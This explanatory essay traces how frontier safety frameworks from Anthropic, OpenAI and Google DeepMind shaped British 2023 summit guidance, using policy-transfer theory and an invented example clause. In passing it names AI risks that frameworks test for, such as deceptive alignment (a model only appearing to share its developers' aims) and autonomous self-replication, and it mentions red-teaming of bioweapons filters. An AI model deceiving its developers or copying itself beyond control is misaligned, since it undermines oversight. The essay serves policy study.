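# How concepts from AI developers' frontier safety frameworks spread into British, Korean, Chinese and international policy texts

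## What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will handle severe dangers from its most capable models. The developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, describes how it will test for them, and ties the results to safeguards and to decisions about further training or release. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Other companies have since published their own, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the South Korean company NAVER, and the model-testing organisation METR lists these in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

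Over the same years, officials and diplomats wrote similar ideas into British summit papers, a Korean statute, a Chinese governance framework and several international documents. How much of this they took from the companies is an open question, and answering it requires a clear understanding of what the companies' frameworks contain.

### From a dangerous ability to a decision

Under a frontier safety framework, a developer about to train its largest model yet picks an ability that could lead to mass harm, such as help making a biological weapon, and works out how an attacker might use it. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which ordinary precautions stop being enough. It chooses this level before any model has reached it. During training, staff test the model at intervals and try to draw out its best performance, because someone who stole the model would do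 the same.

If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies stronger safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy of them can run it. Others control how the model is used, such as filters that block dangerous answers. If these safeguards are not ready, the developer stops training or delays release until they are. The developer also publishes the policy and at least some of the results, and lets outsiders check its work.

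That procedure has six elements, and they make a usable checklist for any government text:

1. scope limited to the most capable models;
2. thresholds set in advance;
3. testing against those thresholds;
4. safeguards that rise with them;
5. a halt promise, meaning an undertaking not to develop or deploy a model if the developer cannot keep its risks below the threshold;
6. publication with outside checks.

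The elements depend on one another. A threshold without a test only describes a danger, and a developer that hasn't committed to halting can proceed before its safeguards are ready.

### Where the developers got the idea

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on US biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and a laboratory must have the equipment and procedures for a level before its staff may handle organisms assigned to it. ASL-1 is for plainly harmless systems, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 is for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 is the next level up. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought other leading models probably belonged there too.

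Anthropic acknowledged that the analogy is weak because the top biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built. It therefore spelled out only ASL-2 and ASL-3, and committed to defining ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic credited the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group now known as METR, with developing the general idea behind its policy, and it mentioned policy proposals then emerging from the UK, the EU and the US. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals helped Anthropic write the policy and published an outline of the general scheme a few days later; OpenAI's framework has much the same structure but uses different terms. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to a British government paper, METR's outline, and the policies of Anthropic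 and OpenAI.

By May 2024, ideas were already passing between companies, a testing organisation and at least one government. Anthropic (2026) has since claimed that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and that the principles behind such policies helped inform laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account, and its own acknowledgements from 2023 complicate it. A government text that resembles Anthropic's policy could have drawn on METR or another government instead.

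### Biological weapons in the first three frameworks

In September 2023, Anthropic set a qualitative threshold for biological risk. An ASL-2 model might provide information about bioweapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberately caused catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

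Anthropic had no finished test for this. It planned to work with biosecurity experts to identify who might attack and how, then which abilities would help attackers most, and finally measurable signs of those abilities. The same document comes much closer to a finished test for a different danger, a model that can copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic listed five sample computer tasks, each a few hours' work for an expert, counted a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries, and set the threshold at half the tasks.

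Three months later OpenAI wrote a ladder with four rungs. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) biological weapons share a category with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones:

- Low: the model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine.
- Medium: it gives experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat.
- High: it enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or enables someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to make a threat at all.
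- Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone to make a known one, or it can carry out the whole process through connected equipment with no human involved.

OpenAI also sketched a test in which biologists with doctorates would write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, some using only a search engine and others using a search engine and GPT. OpenAI would then compare the two groups' success rates. The results in the sketch were placeholders.

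*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version on 17 May 2024, the week before the Seoul AI summit (Semafor, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*). Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and wrote two for biology. A model reaches "bio amateur enablement" if it significantly helps a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and "bio expert enablement" if it significantly helps someone with at least a doctorate to develop new ones that could cause a very severe incident.

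The three companies agreed on the danger but set their thresholds at different levels. A model that lets a complete amateur make a known agent meets one of Google DeepMind's two entry-level thresholds, but OpenAI places it at its highest level. All three also relied on adverbs ("substantially", "meaningfully", "significantly") instead of numbers. A government that copies the idea of a capability threshold still has to decide how much help a model must provide to cross it.

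The companies were more exact about when to test. They scheduled tests by effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted upward for better methods. Anthropic promised to test at every fourfold increase, and designed its tests to give warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase short of real danger. A model that narrowly misses the warning at one test can therefore grow fourfold and still be short of danger at the next. Google DeepMind set both the interval and the buffer at sixfold, so a model that narrowly misses the warning could reach the point of danger by the next test.

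| Element | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Its own models, with no duties for plainly harmless ones | Its own frontier models | Its own frontier models |
| Thresholds | ASL-3 in detail, ASL-4 left for later | Four levels in each of four risk areas | Seven capability levels in four risk areas |
| Testing | Every 4x in effective compute and every three months | As often as needed, including at any rise above 2x | Every 6x and every three months of fine-tuning, as an aim |
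| Safeguards | Security against non-state thieves before training an ASL-3 model; expert attempts at misuse before release | Tighter security from "high" upwards | Graded security and deployment measures, not yet matched to capabilities |
| Halt promise | Pause training or delay release until safeguards are ready | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high", both scored with safeguards in place | Put development or release on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests |
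| Publication and outside checks | Results public after release where possible; outside audits only in a sketch of ASL-4 | Independent audits, at a pace set inside OpenAI | Role of third parties still under study |

The promise to halt is already weaker in the last column, where the word "or" lets Google DeepMind continue. Google DeepMind's summary of the core components of the general approach lists capability levels, ways to detect them, plans for safeguards and, where appropriate, outside involvement. It omits stopping, so anyone who learned the model from that summary would have missed element five.

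### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply, such as South Korea's 10^26 FLOP. Staff use the multiples of effective compute in company frameworks only to decide when to run the next test. A risk threshold is a level of risk, usually likelihood combined with severity of harm, that someone has judged intolerable. A hypothetical example is a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills thousands.

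The same model can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. A chess program could use an enormous amount of computation without helping anyone make a weapon. A smaller model with better training methods could reach a capability threshold while staying below the compute threshold. A model with dangerous knowledge might pose little risk if only a few vetted researchers can use it.

Companies blur the distinction between capability and risk. OpenAI spoke of "risk levels" in 2023, but its definitions of those levels describe abilities. Only the second score, which OpenAI gave a model after adding safeguards, comes close to measuring risk in the strict sense. Anthropic's figures for deaths and damage cover the severity of harm but not its likelihood, and a risk threshold needs both.

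A policy text can adopt one kind of threshold without the others because each requires different evidence. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the arithmetic without access to the model. Measuring capability requires tests, people who know how to run them, and access to the model. Estimating risk requires all of that plus a judgement about attackers, defences and how much harm a society will accept. A legislature without a testing institute has good reason to start with compute, even though it is the poorest guide to danger of the three. Diplomats seeking agreement among many states may find it easier to name an intolerable outcome and leave the measuring to others.

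### The frameworks in 2026

All three companies have rewritten their frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025) added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only appears to share its developers' aims, in February 2025, and version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) followed in September. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches "high" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and requires safeguards during development too for a model that reaches "critical". In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

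Anthropic's changes went further. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure, and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. It also disclosed small lapses under the first version, including a round of tests that finished three days late. Anthropic kept its pledge to pause, which it had earlier called perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. In May 2025 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

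Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has three columns, for capability thresholds, the company's own plans, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will pursue its own plans whatever others do, but it declined to promise that it would meet the industry-wide standard alone. It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence of a significant lead over every competitor. If it instead has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to hold back until it matches them. Both promises apply only to a model powerful enough to speed up AI progress dramatically, and neither applies if a competitor without strong safety measures is close behind.

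Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first is that thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high either, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Anyone who uses capability thresholds, including governments, faces this difficulty. The second reason is that if a careful developer pauses while its competitors continue, the least careful developers set the pace. That argument is much weaker against a law, which can bind every developer in a country at once. Anthropic itself now recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

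The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", and the older texts partly support him. In 2023 Anthropic ruled out using a rival's dangerous model to excuse one of its own. Since version 3.0, it may justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers already impose much of the risk. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, must approve.

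Element six, publication, has grown stronger in Anthropic's policy, while element five has shrunk to special cases. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, and outside review of any report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and reports on its progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one goal, an in-house method for finding ways around the company's bioweapons filters, as completed in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. Policymakers who took the framework as their model in 2023 or 2024, including the governments and companies behind the Seoul commitments, worked from a version that contained element five's full pledge.

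Anthropic can still pause when it chooses, and by July 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said it "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the two situations. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no particular safety or security risk had prompted it, so it was a management decision, not the result of a model reaching a threshold.

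## How to tell a copied policy concept from an adapted one

If a ministry ordered AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and hold back any that failed, the order would look much like Anthropic's 2023 policy. Officials could have taken the idea from Anthropic or another government, or arrived at it independently because they had the same worries. Political scientists have studied cases like this since the 1960s, usually involving policies such as smoking bans and tax reforms. Their theories offer terms for different degrees of borrowing and reasons to doubt that any borrowing took place.

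### How much of the original remains

*Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) describes policy transfer as people using what they know about policies, institutions, administrative arrangements or ideas in one political setting, past or present, to develop policy in another. A company is only loosely a political setting, but the definition works well enough if the developer's framework counts as the source and the ministry's rule as the product.

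Dolowitz and Marsh ask who takes part in a transfer and why, what they transfer, where they find it, how much of the original they keep and what hinders the transfer. They also place transfers on a scale of how freely the borrower acts, from a government looking abroad to solve a problem to an outside power imposing the policy. Many cases fall in between, as when a government chooses to adopt a rule mainly to be accepted as respectable by other countries.

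Their answer to "how much" has four degrees:

- Copying: the borrower takes over the policy directly and completely.
- Emulation: the borrower takes the ideas behind the policy and writes its own details.
- Combination: the borrower mixes parts of several policies.
- Inspiration: a policy elsewhere prompts a change, but the result does not draw on the original.

*Transfer and translation of policy* (Stone, 2012) says that straight copying is unusual. Intermediaries "mutate" ideas as they pass them on, a process Stone calls translation. She also separates the things that can move: goals, institutions, regulatory tools, ideas and people. Two countries can share the goal of having fewer smokers but choose quite different tools to reach it. Ideas move quickly through personal and professional networks but only occasionally become institutions, so an official may know a developer's framework well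 and adopt none of it. The official may even study it and decide to do the opposite, which Stone counts as a negative lesson.

Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread*, gives the recipients of an idea a larger role. He uses "localisation" to describe how local actors rebuild a foreign norm until it fits what they already believe. His cases come from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, whose members accepted a foreign idea about shared security but resisted one that would have weakened their rule against interfering in each other's affairs. Acharya argues that localisation is more likely when the foreign idea can add to the standing of existing leaders and institutions, when local norms are strong, and when credible insiders champion the idea. It is also more likely if the society has a tradition of adapting outside ideas, and if the idea has parts that people can cut or attach to something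 else.

If Acharya's account is right, the parts of a framework that strengthen an existing ministry or procedure should survive in a government's text, and the parts that clash with local practice should disappear. A missing part may therefore have been cut deliberately, but a drafter who had never seen the framework would also have left it out.

### Why governments follow one another

In their *Introduction* to a set of papers on the spread of markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that diffusion occurs when other countries' earlier choices systematically influence a government's decision, sometimes through international organisations or private actors. They hope to disprove the assumption that each government decides independently. Gilardi (2016) adds that diffusion is a process, while convergence is an outcome in which policies become more alike, so countries can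 converge without influencing each other.

Simmons and colleagues offer four mechanisms of diffusion and a way to test each. In learning, a government changes its beliefs after seeing what happened elsewhere, so measurable success in one country should make adoption in others more likely. This test hardly works for frontier safety frameworks, because they exist to prevent catastrophes that have not occurred, and nobody can point to a country or company where they have prevented one. Officials could still learn whether the safety tests in the frameworks are feasible and what they cost.

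Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, faced a milder form of this problem when they studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They could not measure success city by city, so they measured the opportunity to learn, defined as how widely other cities in the state had adopted the same rule. They defended this substitute by arguing that cities rarely repealed these rules and that health research had shown the rules to be effective. They warned that it is harder to say what anyone learned without such evidence.

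Under competition, a government matches the policies of its economic equals because it fears losing investment or export sales to them. Competition can also favour common standards. Shipan and Volden expect a city to be more likely to adopt a policy where uniform rules bring benefits across borders, and less likely where it would lose business to its neighbours.

Coercion includes threats and conditions attached to loans, but Simmons and colleagues also count the monopolisation of information or expertise. An AI developer cannot impose sanctions on a state, but it may employ most of the people who know how to test its models, and a ministry that depends on those people is less able to refuse the developer's concepts. Anyone alleging coercion has to identify the powerful party, show that it wanted the policy, and show how it pressed for it.

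Simmons and colleagues call the remaining mechanism emulation, which invites confusion with Dolowitz and Marsh's degree of the same name. Shipan and Volden call it imitation. A government imitates when it copies another government in order to resemble it. Shipan and Volden compare this to a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. A child who keeps away from a stove after seeing someone burned by it has learned, because the child is responding to the action rather than to the person who took it. Imitation can produce laws that a government has no means of carrying out. Simmons and colleagues cite Strang and Chang's finding that many countries ratified international labour treaties on welfare rights, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in the developed ones.

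The antismoking data contain evidence of all four mechanisms. The effect of imitating larger neighbours faded sooner than the others, and large cities learned more readily and imitated less. In the papers that Simmons and colleagues introduce, the dominant mechanism varies with the policy. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons attribute the spread of investment treaties mainly to competition. Lee and Strang found that governments cut public employment when evidence from abroad favoured cuts but heavily discounted evidence against them, so what governments learned depended on what economists had already taught them to expect.

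These studies could separate the mechanisms because they had data on hundreds of cities, or on many countries over many years. Even so, Shipan and Volden concede that the categories are harder to separate in practice than in theory, since a neighbour's smoking ban offers a lesson, changes the competition for customers and sets an example all at once. There are too few AI policy texts for that kind of statistical work. Researchers can often show that a concept was borrowed, but it is much harder to show why.

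Organisations can also become alike without anyone copying a particular document. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) distinguishes coercive, mimetic and normative pressures that make this happen. Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure grows when goals are ambiguous and the technology is poorly understood, so people follow what a respected organisation is doing. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train together and bring the same habits to each job. If one small profession of model testers staffs both the companies and the government institutes, their documents will resemble each other even if no drafter read the other side's text. It would be wrong to call that resemblance copying, though the companies might still have shaped the profession.

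### Whether "transfer" means anything distinct

Transfer can happen by so many routes and to so many degrees that almost any policy might qualify. In *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, Lodge and James (2003) object that officials nearly always draw on knowledge of some other place or time, so it is hard to separate transfer from ordinary policymaking. "Lesson drawing", the voluntary version, looks to them much like the conventional picture of rational officials searching for solutions. They also complain that the transfer framework combines conflicting theories, and that its proponents have trouble showing what difference transfer makes to the resulting policy.

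Benson and Jordan (2011) discussed the warning about policy transfer as a possible case of "conceptual overstretching", but they also found that researchers had extended the concept well beyond its narrow, state-centred beginnings. Mauricio Dussauge-Laguna, in *On the past and future of policy transfer research* (2012), thought Benson and Jordan had understated how much criticism Dolowitz and Marsh's definition had attracted. Dolowitz and Marsh replied in *The Future of Policy Transfer Research* that their framework was a heuristic, not a theory, and should be judged by whether other people find it useful. They agreed that policies rarely transfer unchanged, and conceded that their early work had asked when transfer leads to success without defining success.

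Defenders who call the framework a heuristic can answer the criticism that it is a bad theory, but they can no longer claim that it explains anything. Lodge and James are largely right about transfer as a general account of how governments behave. Their objection is much weaker against a narrow historical claim, such as that a ministry took its rule on biological weapons from one company's policy, because the source, the borrower and the idea are all specified and documents can provide evidence against it.

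### Four kinds of evidence

Shared wording is the easiest evidence of copying to find, but it is also the easiest to overrate, because phrases such as "severe harm" and "appropriate safeguards" are common in writing about risk. Much stronger evidence comes from shared arbitrary details, such as an odd testing interval, an unusual order in a list, a label that makes sense only in the source, or a repeated mistake. Comparisons across languages need extra care because a translator may use the standard English term for an idea that the drafters worded differently, creating a similarity that isn't in the original.

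A rare detail is stronger evidence of borrowing than a common phrase, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose "severe harm" appears in 60 per cent of texts whose drafters used a developer's framework and in 50 per cent of texts whose drafters had never seen one. A reader who starts out thinking borrowing is 50 per cent likely should raise that estimate only to about 55 per cent on finding the phrase. If a testing interval of "every fourfold increase in computation" appears in 20 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second, finding it should raise the estimate from 50 to about 95 per cent. Not finding it should lower the estimate only to about 45 per cent, because most borrowers would have dropped the detail.

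A stated source is a footnote, acknowledgement, minister's speech or line in the minutes that gives the origin of an idea. It is direct evidence, but people may have reasons to give a misleading account. A government may cite a famous institution for prestige, or avoid citing a company so as not to look unduly influenced by it. The company, however, has an incentive to claim influence. Statements that go against the speaker's interests are the most trustworthy, so an acknowledgement from legislators that a company influenced a law is stronger evidence than the company's own claim.

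A known channel is a person, document or institution through which the idea could have passed, such as an official who used to work for a developer, a consultation response, or a drafting group that included both sides. The existence of a channel doesn't prove that anyone used it, and most channels carry ideas in both directions.

Timing can rule out a source that did not yet exist in any form when a text was drafted, but it can establish little else. Publication dates can mislead. Anthropic published its scheme before ARC Evals did, for example, but credited ARC Evals with the idea. The relevant date is when the drafters could first have seen the idea, including in private drafts.

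Timing and a channel together justify saying that borrowing was possible. A distinctive shared detail or a credible acknowledgement as well makes it probable, and all four together make a strong case. It is better to assess each of the six elements of a framework separately, because a ministry may copy a developer's threshold, invent its own inspection regime and take its penalties from banking law. A single verdict on the whole document usually hides such differences.

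### Common ancestors and independent invention

Two texts can resemble each other because both draw on a third. A health ministry could easily borrow from biosafety levels, as Anthropic did, without having read Anthropic's policy. Features that the developer added, and that the older source lacks, help show whether the ministry also drew on AI frameworks. Graded levels of containment may have come straight from the biosafety manual, but if the ministry also ties them to increases in training computation, it probably had help from someone who knew the AI frameworks, though not necessarily from the developer.

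The alternative is independent invention, where people facing the same problem arrive at the same answer. Simmons and colleagues discuss this in economic policy. When world prices change, many governments react at about the same time, which looks like diffusion even if none of them was watching the others. A startling new AI model could have the same effect. Statisticians call the general difficulty Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in the 1880s that similar customs in different societies might share one origin and so should not count as separate cases. Policy researchers may be tempted to make the opposite mistake and infer a shared origin for policies that arose independently.

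Some policy ideas are more likely than others to be invented independently. Requiring a dangerous product to be tested before release is an obvious idea, and medicines regulators have long done it. Requiring stronger precautions for greater dangers is nearly as obvious. A threshold is a more specific idea when it is defined by how much a model helps an amateur, set before any model reaches it, and tied to a commitment to stop. Finding that whole combination in a government text is stronger evidence of borrowing than finding any one part.

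### An invented clause in four versions

In this invented example, a developer called Calder publishes the following clause: "At every fourfold increase in effective compute, we will test whether the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If it does, we will not release it until our Level 3 safeguards are in place." A year later, a ministry issues a rule that might take any of four forms.

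| The ministry's text | Degree of transfer |
|---|---|
| "At every fourfold increase in effective compute, a provider shall test whether the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If it does, the provider shall not release it until Level 3 safeguards are in place." | Copying |
| "Before offering an advanced model to the public, a provider shall find out whether an untrained person could use it to cause mass casualties. If so, the provider shall withhold the model until it has controls that match the danger." | Emulation |
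| "A provider shall register any model whose training computation exceeds the limit in Schedule 1. It shall test whether the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If it does, the provider shall obtain a permit under the Dangerous Pathogens Act before release." | Combination |
| "The Minister shall appoint a committee on artificial intelligence and biological security, which shall report to Parliament every year." | Inspiration |

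The reference to "Level 3" shows that the first version was copied, since the ministry's rule has no Level 1 or 2. Stone, quoting the political scientist Jason Sharman, calls this kind of cutting and pasting "policy plagiarism" and notes that it can carry over the original's mistakes. But even with the same wording, the ministry has turned a promise that Calder could later withdraw into a legal duty for every provider.

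The emulated version keeps a capability threshold, a test and a bar on release, but shares almost no wording with Calder's clause. Emulation, a common ancestor and independent invention would explain the text alone equally well. A ministry memo summarising Calder's policy, dated before the first draft, would support emulation. If the archive instead held the ministry's ten-year-old rule for companies that sell synthetic DNA, and that rule had the same structure, the ministry would more likely have adapted it. Dolowitz and Marsh's definition would also count that as transfer, because it includes transfer from past settings. Lodge and James object to this breadth.

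The combined version draws on three sources. Its sentence about the novice is copied from Calder, although the rule as a whole is not. In this example, the computation limit matches a neighbouring country's statute, and the permit comes from the ministry's own law on pathogens. Acharya's theory fits the permit well, because the foreign idea now adds to the authority of an existing licensing office, and Calder's promise to wait for its own safeguards has become a decision for that office.

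The text about the committee contains no threshold, test or condition for release, and nothing else that links it to Calder. A government could have set up such a committee for many reasons. Only outside evidence, such as the minister telling Parliament that Calder's policy had prompted the decision, would justify the word "inspiration". Inspiration is the easiest degree to overclaim, because a developer can claim to have inspired nearly anything that came later.

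Evidence of unpublished exchanges could reverse the apparent direction of influence. If the ministry had circulated the emulated version to companies in a closed consultation six months before Calder published its clause, and Calder had sent comments, the ministry would be the likelier source, even though the published texts and their dates would be unchanged.

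## The British summit documents of 2023

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Beforehand, ministers asked the leading AI companies for their safety policies, and officials wrote a guide to what such policies might contain, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The guide came out less than six weeks after Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, and it includes all six elements of such a framework in some form.

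### The request to the companies

The government opened formal talks with other countries and AI developers on 4 September. One of its five aims for the summit was to discuss "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take", according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). That ministerial statement also called industry collaboration the "backbone" of the British approach. It is dated 19 September, the day Anthropic's policy took effect.

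In the same month Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, asked the companies for their policies. MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, reports in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that the request went to seven companies and covered nine policy areas. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their policies on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's web page for the policies also lists the seventh company, Inflection.

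The first of the nine areas was "responsible capability scaling", and Anthropic used that phrase as the title of its reply. Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" by the government's support for the idea, that it agreed such a protocol was key, and that "this motivated the publication" of its own policy. "This" could refer to the government's support or to Anthropic's own conviction, and only the first reading would mean that ministers helped to prompt the first frontier safety framework. The second reading fits Anthropic's September announcement better, because Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, now METR, there for the framework that "inspired our approach".

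The government published its guide on the same day as the companies' replies. Six of the guide's nine processes came from promises that leading companies had made in July 2023. Officials added two more, on monitoring misuse and controlling training data. The remaining process, responsible capability scaling, comes first in the guide, and the government described it in its press release as "something several are already putting into action". By the government's own account, then, seven of the nine processes had a basis in what companies were doing or had promised to do.

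### Responsible capability scaling and its likely sources

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) came out a week after Anthropic's policy and set out five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The seven practices in the British passage largely overlap with these components.

| Element | METR | Anthropic | UK government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mainly developers "who seek to push the frontier" | Future versions of its own model, Claude | A "very small number" of developers |
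| Thresholds | "Specific observations about dangerous capabilities" | "Capability thresholds" | "Risk thresholds" with "specific, testable observations" |
| Testing | Procedures for "promptly catching early warning signs" | At every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | At "pre-specified checkpoints", with no interval given |
| Safeguards | "Protective measures" against catastrophic risks | "Containment Measures" and "Deployment Measures" for each level | "Specific additional mitigations" at each threshold |
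| Halt promise | Asks whether the developer is "prepared to pause" | "We commit to pause the scaling" or delay deployment | "Preparations to pause development and/or deployment" |
| Publication and outside checks | Verification by "key stakeholders" and "third-party critique" | Test results public "where possible" | Details to governments and other companies, public summaries as an option, "external verification" |

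Most of these similarities are too general to prove much. Two smaller details are harder to explain without borrowing.

Anthropic introduced its safety "buffer" to avoid "overshooting" a threshold during training. British officials also warned developers about "overshooting" and recommended "intentionally lower buffer thresholds to trigger actions". METR's post uses neither "buffer" nor "overshooting". The officials left out Anthropic's figures (the fourfold interval and the sixfold buffer) but kept the reasoning behind them.

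The other detail is that the British guidance on model testing gives "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an example of something to test for. That was METR's own name for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Anthropic generally wrote only "autonomous replication". The British text therefore probably draws on both organisations and on the July promises, which makes it a combination in Dolowitz and Marsh's sense.

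Officials also changed the concepts they borrowed. They called the thresholds "risk thresholds" and defined them as limits on acceptable risk, giving cyberattacks and fraud as examples. Anthropic's policy had covered only catastrophes, and the company dealt with bias and misinformation elsewhere. The British thresholds are still partly capability thresholds, because officials tied them to dangerous capabilities and gave no likelihoods. But officials also told developers to reassess the remaining risk once safeguards were in place, and suggested accepting it only if it was "as low as reasonably practicable". British health and safety regulators had used that test for decades, so its addition is an example of what Acharya calls localisation.

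In the summary of the British passage, officials asked only for preparations to pause. In the fuller text, they gave an example of such preparations, warning customers that they might lose access to a model, but went further by suggesting that developers "proactively commit to only proceed" with certain steps if the agreed safeguards were in place. That is in substance a promise to halt if they were not. The officials left out the exceptions that Anthropic and METR had described. Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling up recklessly, and METR thought a developer might sometimes continue if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to stop them.

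The British guide was not binding, so it had little need for exceptions. The UK government called it a "potential menu" and said that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". British officials turned Anthropic's promise into a suggestion for Anthropic and all its main competitors.

The largest British addition was a role for the state. Anthropic planned to consult governments before loosening its rules in an emergency, but not routinely when a model reached a threshold. Under the British guide, a developer would tell "relevant government authorities" when a model reached a threshold and again before deployment. Before training, it would also explain to them why the run did not pose an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would get versions of the model without safeguards, as well as the means to train it further. Acharya's theory would predict additions like these,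 since the government was then building an organisation that needed this access.

### The Taskforce and its advisers

That organisation was the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside Donelan's department. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, described its staff and advisers in the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), published on 7 September. The expert advisory board had seven members:

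- Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher;
- Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and a former team leader at OpenAI;
- three senior officials from intelligence and national security;
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor and medical leader;
- Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit.

Christiano, whom METR credited with "much of the intellectual content and design" of responsible scaling policies, was advising the Taskforce in the weeks when officials were preparing a guide that included these policies. ARC Evals was also one of the Taskforce's partners and was due to work closely with it before the summit.

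METR also pointed to a connection with the minister. It opens its post by saying that it had been "consulting with several parties" on these policies, and a footnote to those words cites a speech and tweets by Donelan, Anthropic's announcement, and a press release from a California state senator. METR had an interest in showing that important people were listening, but the footnote is good evidence that Donelan was discussing responsible scaling in public before her department published its guide.

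The Taskforce's researchers came from the same small profession. Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June the department employed one frontier AI researcher. Eleven weeks later he had a team with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had also promised the team access to their models. In his second report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth said that the research team's capacity had tripled. Computer Weekly reported that the new arrivals included Jade Leung, a specialist in frontier AI governance at OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an AI ethics team at Twitter.

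Hogarth argued that the Taskforce was needed because, without a neutral tester, the companies would be "marking their own homework". Yet he could find few qualified testers who had not worked for or with the companies. The normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell describe could therefore explain some of the resemblance between the documents.

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, as Donelan told a House of Lords committee on 2 November 2023 (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). By February 2024, the institute had hired the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, and Chowdhury had left, according to techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced in May 2024 that Leung had become Chief Technology Officer.

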